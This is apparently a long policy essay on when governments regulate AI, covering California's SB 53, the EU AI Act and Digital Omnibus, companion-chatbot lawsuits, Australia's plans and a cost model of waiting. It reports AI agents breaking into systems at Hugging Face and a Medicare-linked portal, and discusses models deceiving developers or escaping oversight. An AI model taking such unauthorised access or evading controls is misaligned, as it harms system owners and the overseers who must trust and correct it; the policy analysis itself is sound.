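California's SB 53 does not require a public transparency report for a model that never leaves the company, because such a model does not meet the law's definition of deployment. A large developer's safety framework must still cover the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review those risks before it uses a model "extensively internally". It also sends the state confidential summaries of them, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

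Kwon and Casper point out that the statute does not define "extensively", and that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently.

SB 53's rules on incidents are narrower still. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the damage reaches the statute's threshold for a catastrophe. Deception counts if a model uses it to defeat its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but not during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, depending mainly on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the sense the statute requires.

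The duties on internal use in New York's RAISE Act are almost identical in the amendment that legislators introduced in January 2026 (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)). But a developer needs the agreement of the state's new AI office to report less often than every three months, and the office may pass the summaries to other agencies. Once the Act takes effect in January, large developers must file ownership statements. Officials can use these to find out whom to ask about internal models, but not to find out which models exist.

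The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system, which is a model combined with software that lets people use it. A company that supplies a system for its own use puts it "into service", so the Act seems to cover internal systems. But the duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market.

Recital 97 of the Act partly closes this gap. If a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market" (ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). Since staff normally use a model through a system, Kwon and Casper think the recital covers most internal use of general-purpose models.

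The same recital exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, "should always" be subject to the relevant duties, according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The natural reading is that a frontier developer cannot use the exemption.

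A company could still argue that its model is only for research. The Act excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo treats the question as open but doubts that either provision exempts internal use in general. A model that also writes code for a commercial product, for example, would have more than one purpose.

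Even if the Act applies to a model used only inside a company, regulators may learn little about it. Kwon and Casper explain that the Code of Practice requires a company to submit a detailed report when it places a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

A late rule could do more about internal use than about open weights, because the company still has the only copy of the model and can switch it off. Kwon and Casper suggest applying safety duties once a company relies on a model for important work, or once the model has used a certain amount of computing power. A computing threshold is easier to check but may not reflect the danger. Kwon and Casper also discuss continuous logs that inspectors could examine, and a ban on outside releases until a company's internal use complies with the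 rules.

Regulating any of these practices requires information that governments do not yet have. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and weights, but they would first have to know there was something to ask for. METR's access to Anthropic lets a few outsiders see more, but only because the company agreed to it.

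Internal use is also becoming harder to give up. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. A company told to switch off its best internal model would lose much of its capacity to work and would worry that rivals were still using theirs.

### Companion chatbots

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Its users create and talk to characters, which can play a tutor, a friend or a romantic partner. No American statute dealt specifically with companion chatbots, so the company decided who could use them and how a character should respond if a user mentioned suicide. It allowed Americans to use the service from the age of 13. In 2023, investors valued the company at $1 billion.

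Companion chatbots spread quickly among children. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion, and about half were regular users.

In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Other families also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

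Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused those deaths. Causation is hard to establish because lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot. Some users also report benefits. Maples and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika, another companion app, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). The survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, but a complete ban could take away something that helps some people.

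California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, three years after Character.AI's launch. Since January 2026, it has required operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide, which must include referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
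- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The extra protections for minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age, which gives a careless operator a reason not to check. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He worried that it could amount to a total ban for minors.

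Character.AI then voluntarily did much of what the vetoed bill might have forced it to do. In late October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and it did so in late November, 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death. SB 243 had not yet taken effect and did not require this. The lawsuits, pressure from regulators and bad publicity are more likely causes, though the company may also have expected stricter laws.

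On 12 October 2026 Character.ai filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)). The lawsuits contributed, but the business was losing money anyway. According to figures from its chief executive, relayed by Bot Mutiny, it spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that litigation can close down an AI company.

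Injured people may get little from a remedy that comes late. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private suits against a company, and families with unpaid claims then have to compete with its other creditors.

In December the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to take over the platform for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The platform has 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

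State officials had tried to influence the terms of the sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that the draft contract for bidders left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. The final deal does exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. But the platform will keep operating, and SB 243 would allow the new owner to admit children again if it followed the rules on reminders and content.

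Legal pressure has also spread to general-purpose chatbots, which many people use as companions. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Unlike the families, the states can seek changes to the product for all their residents without proving that it caused a particular death.

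The Federal Trade Commission began in September 2025 by ordering seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested and monitored their companion chatbots' effects on children. It can require such answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency already had the powers it used in both inquiries, so it could have asked about companion chatbots well before the first lawsuits.

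### Reversibility, visibility and who bears the harm

| | Open weights | Internal use | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a late rule can undo | Nothing already published, but it can restrict later releases and misuse | The company can switch the model off, but its influence on later models remains | The operator can change or close the service, but injuries and deaths remain |
| What outsiders can see | The model, but rarely who uses it or for what | Very little unless the company or an employee tells them | The service, but private conversations usually only after a complaint |
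| Who bears most of the harm | Third parties, such as people depicted in abusive images | Third parties, such as Hugging Face | Users and their families |

Companion chatbots are the easiest of these practices to change, yet they have drawn the strongest legal response. Families knew which product their children had used, could often recover the conversations and had a company to sue. By contrast, a person whose face appears in an abusive image may never learn which model produced it, and the model's developer may be in another country. Even OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

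Politicians and courts thus respond first to harm they can see, largely regardless of whether the practice can be reversed. With chatbots, there was still time to correct the product, but children were harmed before the rules changed. Waiting for visible harm would be much worse with open weights, because the model will be on thousands of computers by the time anyone can identify the victims. Internal use might produce no identifiable victim until an accident, so legislators who wait for a victim would have to write rules without knowing what companies had normally been doing.

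Market pressure also depends on who is harmed. Parents who know a companion app is dangerous can keep their child away from it, and losing customers gives the company a reason to improve. People harmed by an altered open model or an escaped internal one are usually not the developer's customers, so they cannot put pressure on it by leaving.

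## What happened in jurisdictions that waited and in those that legislated early

Other governments faced the same questions as the United States and answered them at very different times. The European Union proposed a comprehensive law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Britain promised a much narrower one in 2024 and has repeatedly put it off. The table compares seven jurisdictions.

| | What it decided and when | What it left open | What filled the gap | What later change costs |
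|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act in force since August 2024, but in July 2026 legislators postponed the main duties for high-risk systems | How accurate, robust or well supervised most high-risk systems must be | Providers' own documentation | Systems sold before the new dates can stay on sale unchanged |
| United Kingdom | Promised a bill on the most powerful models in July 2024, then repeatedly deferred it | Whether a developer must let anyone test its models | Voluntary testing by a state institute | Ministers would have to make access compulsory without losing the companies' cooperation |
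| China | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023), generative AI (2023) and labels (2025) | Research and internal use, and most catastrophic risks | A voluntary national framework and company policies | Companies adjust to each new rule |
| South Korea | Broad law passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Penalties, for at least the first year | Official guidance | Little so far, because the maximum fine is small |
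| Japan | Law to promote AI passed in May 2025 | Nearly all binding duties on developers | Government guidelines and company policies | Japan would have to add duties and penalties to a law built on cooperation |
| Canada | Bill introduced in 2022, lapsed in 2025 | Almost everything specific to frontier AI | A voluntary code and company policies | Parliament has to start again |
| Australia | Dropped mandatory guardrails in 2025, announced a regulator in November 2026 | Testing, security and incident reporting, until a bill passes | Voluntary guidance and companies' own decisions | More than two years since the first proposal, and an urgent review after a breach |

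### How Europe's law came to wait for its standards

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The postponement affected high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

The Act requires a tool that screens CVs, for example, to be appropriately accurate, but doesn't give a figure or a way to measure accuracy. EU product laws usually leave such details to technical standards, which engineers can revise more easily than legislators can revise a statute. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write the standards for the AI Act.

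After the standards bodies publish a standard, the European Commission checks it against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the citation gives the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then show another way that its tool is accurate enough.

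The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, 14 months before the Act was published. A presentation released by the Council of the EU gives the original deadline as April 2025 and the revised one as August 2026, though Just Security puts the missed deadline in August 2025. The revised deadline fell in the month when most high-risk duties were due to begin, so companies would have had no time to adopt the standards even if they had been delivered on schedule.

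In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if national members had already approved the draft in a consultation. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The two bodies defer comments from the consultation to the standard's next version, so the first version may stand unchanged for some time despite objections.

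One standard, on quality management, has since completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It covers how a company organises its compliance work and does not specify how many good candidates the CV tool may wrongly reject. The risk management standard was still a draft in May (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). The catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, gives a publication date of 12 January 2027.

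The Act did not make the duties conditional on the standards, so legislators could have let the duties begin without them. The Commission could also have filled the gap itself by writing mandatory "common specifications", but MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that it was not considering them. It also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. At that time, several member states had not named an authority to enforce the rules, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

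### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU instead amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, though the Council and Parliament had agreed on the change in May.

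According to the regulation's preamble, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission originally proposed tying the start of the duties to the arrival of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as final limits. Legislators instead made those dates fixed. This gave companies certainty, but the duties can no longer start sooner if standards are ready early.

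Late standards do not fully explain the Omnibus, which also made changes unrelated to them. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, weakened a duty to train staff in AI, and removed machinery from the Act's direct application. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's announcement, quotes a Cypriot minister calling the amendment a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Snow (2026), in *Nobody is governing AI*, points to lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from Washington.

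Lobbying alone doesn't explain the outcome either. Legislators didn't change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to the leading American developers. They also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. They acted after Grok, the AI system on the social network X, produced many sexualised deepfakes of women and girls in late 2025. The ban has applied since December 2026.

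Even this ban relies partly on what companies do. A provider whose system was not designed to make such images escapes the ban if it has adequate safeguards. The preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently rare. Regulators can apply the second condition without relying on the industry, but they will have to look at industry practice to apply the first, because the state of the art is whatever the best companies have achieved.

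### Providers' documents as the measure

Until a standard exists, the maker of the CV tool has to set its own level of accuracy and record its reasons. According to Just Security, courts and regulators will probably look to that document when the first complaints arrive. For most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, the provider also does the official assessment itself. The main exception is biometric systems, which may need an outside assessor. Without a standard, providers would therefore often assess their systems only against criteria they wrote themselves.

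Just Security cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of the danger. The tax authority used an algorithm to score claims for the risk of fraud, wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and disproportionately targeted parents with immigrant backgrounds. The programme had no published limit on its error rate that would have automatically stopped it. A limit might have exposed the errors sooner, but it would not have solved the whole problem, because Dutch law at the time also made families repay large sums over minor mistakes.

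The European delay will also have a lasting effect. A high-risk system can stay on the market without new obligations if the provider sold the first unit before the new date and does not significantly change the design. If the CV tool goes on sale in November 2027, its maker can still sell it in 2030 without meeting the requirements that apply to a rival launched a month later. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, including those that would make a tool fairer. Software changes often, so many systems will probably lose this exemption within a few years, but regulators will have to argue about which changes were significant.

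### What an early law can miss

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT launched, and legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the finished Act is similarly ill-suited to agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that its provider and user have clearly separate roles. Neither assumption holds well for an agent that chooses its own tools and adapts to what it finds.

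In one example, Anthropic let its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and once offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for AI systems apply only to products that already need safety certification and to eight listed areas, such as education and justice. Running a shop is in neither group, so the company running it would have few duties, though the developer would still have duties for the underlying model.

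Starting early did give the EU a bill to amend when general-purpose models arrived, while Britain and Australia had none. EU legislators also had a set of definitions and negotiators who knew the subject, and they agreed on rules for the new models within about a year of ChatGPT's launch.

### Australia's two reversals

In January 2024 the Australian government acknowledged that existing laws were not sufficient for AI. That September its industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, including transparency, accountability and risk management. *Australia's AI policy vacuum*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations that is critical of the government, describes the retreat that followed. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort". By the end of October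 a new minister, Tim Ayres, was promoting voluntary frameworks instead. According to the article, 77% of Australians thought AI regulation was necessary, so public opinion probably didn't cause the retreat.

A National AI Plan followed in December 2025. Ayres said it focused on "capturing the economic opportunities of AI", sharing the benefits and keeping people safe (Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025)).

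In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached public and nonpublic files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). The government learned of this only in September, when OpenAI reported it. Australia had no rule for how quickly an AI developer must tell the government that its model has broken into a computer system, so the timing was left to OpenAI.

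In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures against rogue agents (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Those measures were Australians' main new protection for the time being.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and binding duties for frontier developers. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would also have to assess risks and keep publishing information about their safety frameworks (White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).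 The government's AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models, so companies would not choose their own evaluator. The security duty covers development as well as deployment, so it could apply to models that a company never releases.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One was to consider a new offence that would apply when a model causes harm and its company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The proposed offence suggests that officials at least doubted that existing criminal law covered the case.

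None of this is law yet. The government had set no date for introducing a bill when EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) described the plan, and ten days later the regulator was still at the planning stage. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had reported in September that new laws could start in 2027.

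Australia was already returning to regulation when OpenAI disclosed the breach, as Albanese had announced a national framework in July. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) lists the framework's subjects as copyright, education, the workforce and energy, and Gupta (2026), in *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*, describes similar priorities. In October, after the disclosure, the government consulted on mandatory standards that also covered frontier model safety (International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026)). The breach is therefore probably a better explanation of why the new rules will cover frontier safety than of why Australia is making new rules.

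The guardrails Australia dropped in 2025 probably would not have prevented the breach. They dealt mainly with AI in settings such as healthcare and employment, though Husic's paper also proposed covering the most capable general-purpose models. A duty to report incidents promptly would have helped more, by giving the government up to three months of extra warning. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so the known harm from the delay is small. That was partly luck, because the government would have been just as late to learn of a serious intrusion.

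### Britain, Canada and Japan: little binding law

Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in July 2024. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Ministers then put the bill off, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration, and later spoke of a wider bill that would also cover copyright.

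Britain has a strong government testing body, the AI Security Institute, which was set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. Its staff can tell a developer about a dangerous ability they find, but no British statute lets them demand access to a model or stop its release.

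Britain is therefore waiting with much better information than Canada or Australia had. If ministers legislate, they will know which tests are practical and how long they take. But the arrangement also gives them a reason to hesitate. The institute needs the companies' goodwill to get early access, and if the companies disliked a new law, it could lose that access before the new powers took effect.

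Canada tried to legislate earlier. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define most of the duties later. According to Just Security, industry, unions, academics and civil society groups objected that they could not judge a law whose rules did not exist yet. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, which European legislators found after passing it.

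In Canada, a voluntary code from 2023 and the companies' own policies apply in place of the lapsed bill. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 showed how much those policies matter. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not told the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its own threshold for a referral. After public criticism, OpenAI revised the threshold. The bill might also have left this decision to OpenAI, because it did not specify when a chatbot company must call the police.

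Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 whose main purpose is to promote AI research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful incidents and give advice, but the law sets no penalties. Japan chose to rely on existing law and persuasion, so it is less silent than Canada. But a developer deciding how to test a frontier model for the Japanese market will find guidelines and very few binding requirements.

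### China and South Korea: binding rules with limits

China's regulators have written binding AI rules for one use at a time, and the country has passed no general AI statute. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules for synthetic media such as deepfakes in January 2023. Rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT launched. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

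China's rules on generative AI require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical document from early 2024 sets specific numerical requirements, which European companies are still waiting for. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse. Chinese officials could move quickly because, unlike EU officials, they did not need the agreement of 27 countries and a parliament.

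Many of those questions test for political content that the Communist Party forbids, so a high pass rate is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The rules also exempt companies that research or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public. On catastrophic risks, such as losing control of a model, China has relied mainly on a voluntary framework published in 2024 and updated in 2025. Narrow rules let regulators act early on the harms that worried them most, but left frontier safety about as unregulated as in the United States.

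South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users about generative AI, sets rules for "high-impact" systems, and makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce their risks. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt.

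Unlike the European delay, South Korea's postpones the penalties but leaves the duties in force, so officials can find out what companies struggle with before fining anyone. The delay may not matter much to frontier developers, though. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the safety duties for large models start at 10^26 computing operations, the same high threshold as California's.

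### The same companies in most markets

These differences are harder to interpret because a few American companies supply most of the frontier models used outside China, so one government's rule can protect people in another country. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the AI Act covers any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as well as systems whose output is used in the EU. A developer that evaluates a model to comply with the Act is usually evaluating the same model it sells in the UK and Japan. California's SB 53 has similar effects abroad.

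If the European duty to evaluate models prevented accidents, British users of the same models would have fewer accidents too. A researcher comparing the two places would see no difference and might conclude that the European rule had achieved nothing.

A legally required safeguard built into a model usually protects everyone who uses the model, while an incident report helps mainly the government that receives it. California and the EU can both require developers to report certain incidents to their own officials, but Australia received no warning of the Medicare breach through those rules.

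A company can also offer different products in different places. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. After the Grok scandal, X combined a worldwide measure with a local one. In January 2026, under pressure from several governments, it said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing anywhere in the world, and would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The first measure also protected people in countries that had done nothing, but the second did not.

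Cases like Grok are the best available evidence of causation because the same product reached many jurisdictions in the same weeks. The second measure followed national laws directly, which is good evidence that the laws had an effect. The first measure is harder to credit to any one government because regulators, users and advertisers were all complaining at once.

Comparing national outcomes is much weaker evidence. The EU has fewer frontier developers than the United States, but the gap existed well before the AI Act took effect, so the Act cannot have created it. Causation may partly run the other way, because a government with few frontier developers has less to lose by regulating them. Governments also watch one another, so jurisdictions are not independent trials of early and late legislation. Australia's plan for independent evaluation, for example, came after Illinois had enacted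 such a requirement and California and New York had dropped one.

Following one country over time gives better clues. Australia dropped its proposal, had a breach and then added frontier safety to its plans, and officials linked the addition to the breach. The European record shows that passing a statute is not enough to end regulatory silence. Both findings concern how governments behave and don't show how many accidents an earlier law would have prevented. No country has yet had frontier rules in force for long enough to tell.

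### The race argument

In almost every capital, some argue for waiting because a rival country will build the most powerful AI first if domestic companies have to follow safety rules and the rival's do not. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on American state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose to China. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that year that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

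Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that AI matters to national security and asks whether removing rules would deliver the security its supporters promise. He finds that their argument depends on three assumptions:

- A country that moves faster gains a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow companies down substantially.
- The security gained from speed is greater than the security lost by having fewer safeguards.

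Against the first, Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues that if an advantage disappears that quickly, it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for it. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and he cites research that has generally found environmental regulation to have small effects on competitiveness. On the third, he argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and in the long run leads countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

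The shrinking gap supports Abiri's argument less than he suggests. If rivals are only months apart, a country that slows down for six months could lose its lead entirely, which is what supporters of the race argument fear. The figure shows that a lead is hard to keep, but even a few months' lead might matter if the leading country could use its models to find flaws in a rival's computer systems first, or to speed up its own AI research.

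His second reply is stronger, at least for the rules that legislatures have passed. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents take staff time, but they do not stop a company from training its next model. The environmental evidence is only a rough guide, because a car maker that falls a year behind can usually catch up. A rule that made developers wait for months of laboratory tests would slow them much more, so the race argument is more persuasive against that kind of rule.

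Some safety rules, such as a duty to protect model weights from foreign spies, also help a country stay ahead. A rival that steals the weights gets the benefit of years of work without having to do it, so even a government that cares only about winning has reason to impose this duty.

Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", because each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them less safe. If a country gains by deregulating alone, each government is acting sensibly in its own interest, and only an agreement between them can stop the race. If deregulation harms even the country that does it, as his replies to the three assumptions imply, each government should regulate without waiting for a treaty. In that case, he has to explain why governments deregulate anyway. His answer is that the story of a race suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians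 who want a simple message.

That answer also makes it hard to tell how much the fear of losing drives delay, because a politician who opposes regulation for other reasons can cite China as an excuse. Competitiveness seems to have had some influence in the EU, since it is among the official reasons for the Omnibus. But China, the rival that American officials most often cite, imposed binding rules on generative AI in 2023 to control what it considered dangerous, even while it was trying to catch up.

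Fear of foreign rivals can also lead a government to intervene. The Trump administration wanted American companies to stay ahead, yet in June 2026 it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

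## When waiting is better than acting: models of regulatory timing

A government may also delay regulating AI because it will know more about the technology next year, and a law it passes today may turn out to be unnecessary or badly aimed. Economists have long studied this trade-off between acting now and waiting to learn more in environmental policy, and since 2023 several have modelled it for AI.

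### The option argument

Suppose a mining company owns land with copper under it. If it digs a mine and the price of copper then falls, it can't get back what it spent. By waiting a year, it can dig if the price is good and keep its money if the price is bad. Economists call the right to decide later a real option. The option value of waiting is what the company gains by keeping its choice open until it knows more.

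Rinehart argues that regulators hold the same kind of option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve. On this view, a new law has to bring enough benefit to make up for the flexibility that legislators lose by passing it.

In *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, Rinehart (2025) counted 444 AI bills pending in the states before the end of January 2025 and criticised two of them. The Texas bill, TRAIGA, would have placed duties on developers, distributors and deployers of any size, and created a council that could issue binding rules on "ethical" AI. Virginia's HB 2094 used terms such as "consequential decisions" that courts would have had to define. Both bills dealt largely with discrimination by automated systems, which the federal government was already pursuing under existing law in cases against Meta and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rinehart wanted legislators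 to focus on actual harms and close gaps in existing statutes. Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094 in March 2025, and Texas passed a much narrower version of TRAIGA in June.

The option argument suits these two bills fairly well, because victims of a biased algorithm already had some remedies while legislators waited. It is less convincing for frontier safety. Rinehart answers that speculative risks belong at the federal level and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But a government can detect little inside a company that has no duty to disclose anything, and it may discover that an open-weight model is dangerous only after the model can no longer be withdrawn.

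Rinehart also counts only one kind of irreversible loss. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, modelled a policy with unrecoverable costs that prevents irreversible damage. For example, a power station cannot recover the money it spends on a filter, but a lake poisoned without the filter may never recover. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, explain that unrecoverable costs favour laxer policy, while irreversible damage favours stricter policy. A government that waits can still regulate later, but it may then be too late to prevent the damage.

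*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when companies should adopt AI, cites earlier work showing that a delayed decision is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful choice still to make. A mining company's title deed secures its right to act later, but a legislature with the legal power to regulate next year may not have the votes.

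### A small model of waiting

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A government can pass a safety law now at a cost of c, which includes companies' spending on compliance and any useful products that the law prevents. If it waits, it learns whether the risk is high, which has probability p. If the risk is low, the government never needs the law and pays nothing. If the risk is high, society suffers harm h and the government then passes the law at a cost of c(1 + k). The extra cost k comes from having to change practices that have become entrenched, which is the later half of the Collingridge dilemma. On average, waiting is cheaper than acting if

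p(h + c(1 + k)) < c

Let c = 10, p = 0.3 and h = 5. If entrenchment adds half to the cost of the law (k = 0.5), waiting costs 0.3 × (5 + 15) = 6, so the government should wait. If entrenchment triples the cost (k = 2), waiting costs 0.3 × (5 + 30) = 10.5, slightly more than the 10 it costs to act now. The two choices cost the same when k is about 1.8. This threshold is high because there is a 70% chance that nobody will need the law.

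So far, the government always acts once it knows that the risk is high. Suppose instead that it acts with probability q, and that if it fails to act, society suffers a later harm H. Waiting is then cheaper if

p(h + q × c(1 + k) + (1 − q) × H) < c

With k = 0.5, q = 0.5 and H = 60, waiting costs 0.3 × (5 + 7.5 + 30) = 12.75. That is more than twice the earlier figure of 6, although the technology and the law are the same. The table holds c = 10 and h = 5 and varies the other assumptions.

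| Chance of high risk (p) | Entrenchment (k) | Chance of acting later (q) | Later harm (H) | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | None | 6 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | None | 10.5 | Act now |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 12.75 | Act now |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60 | 8.7 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 4.25 | Wait |

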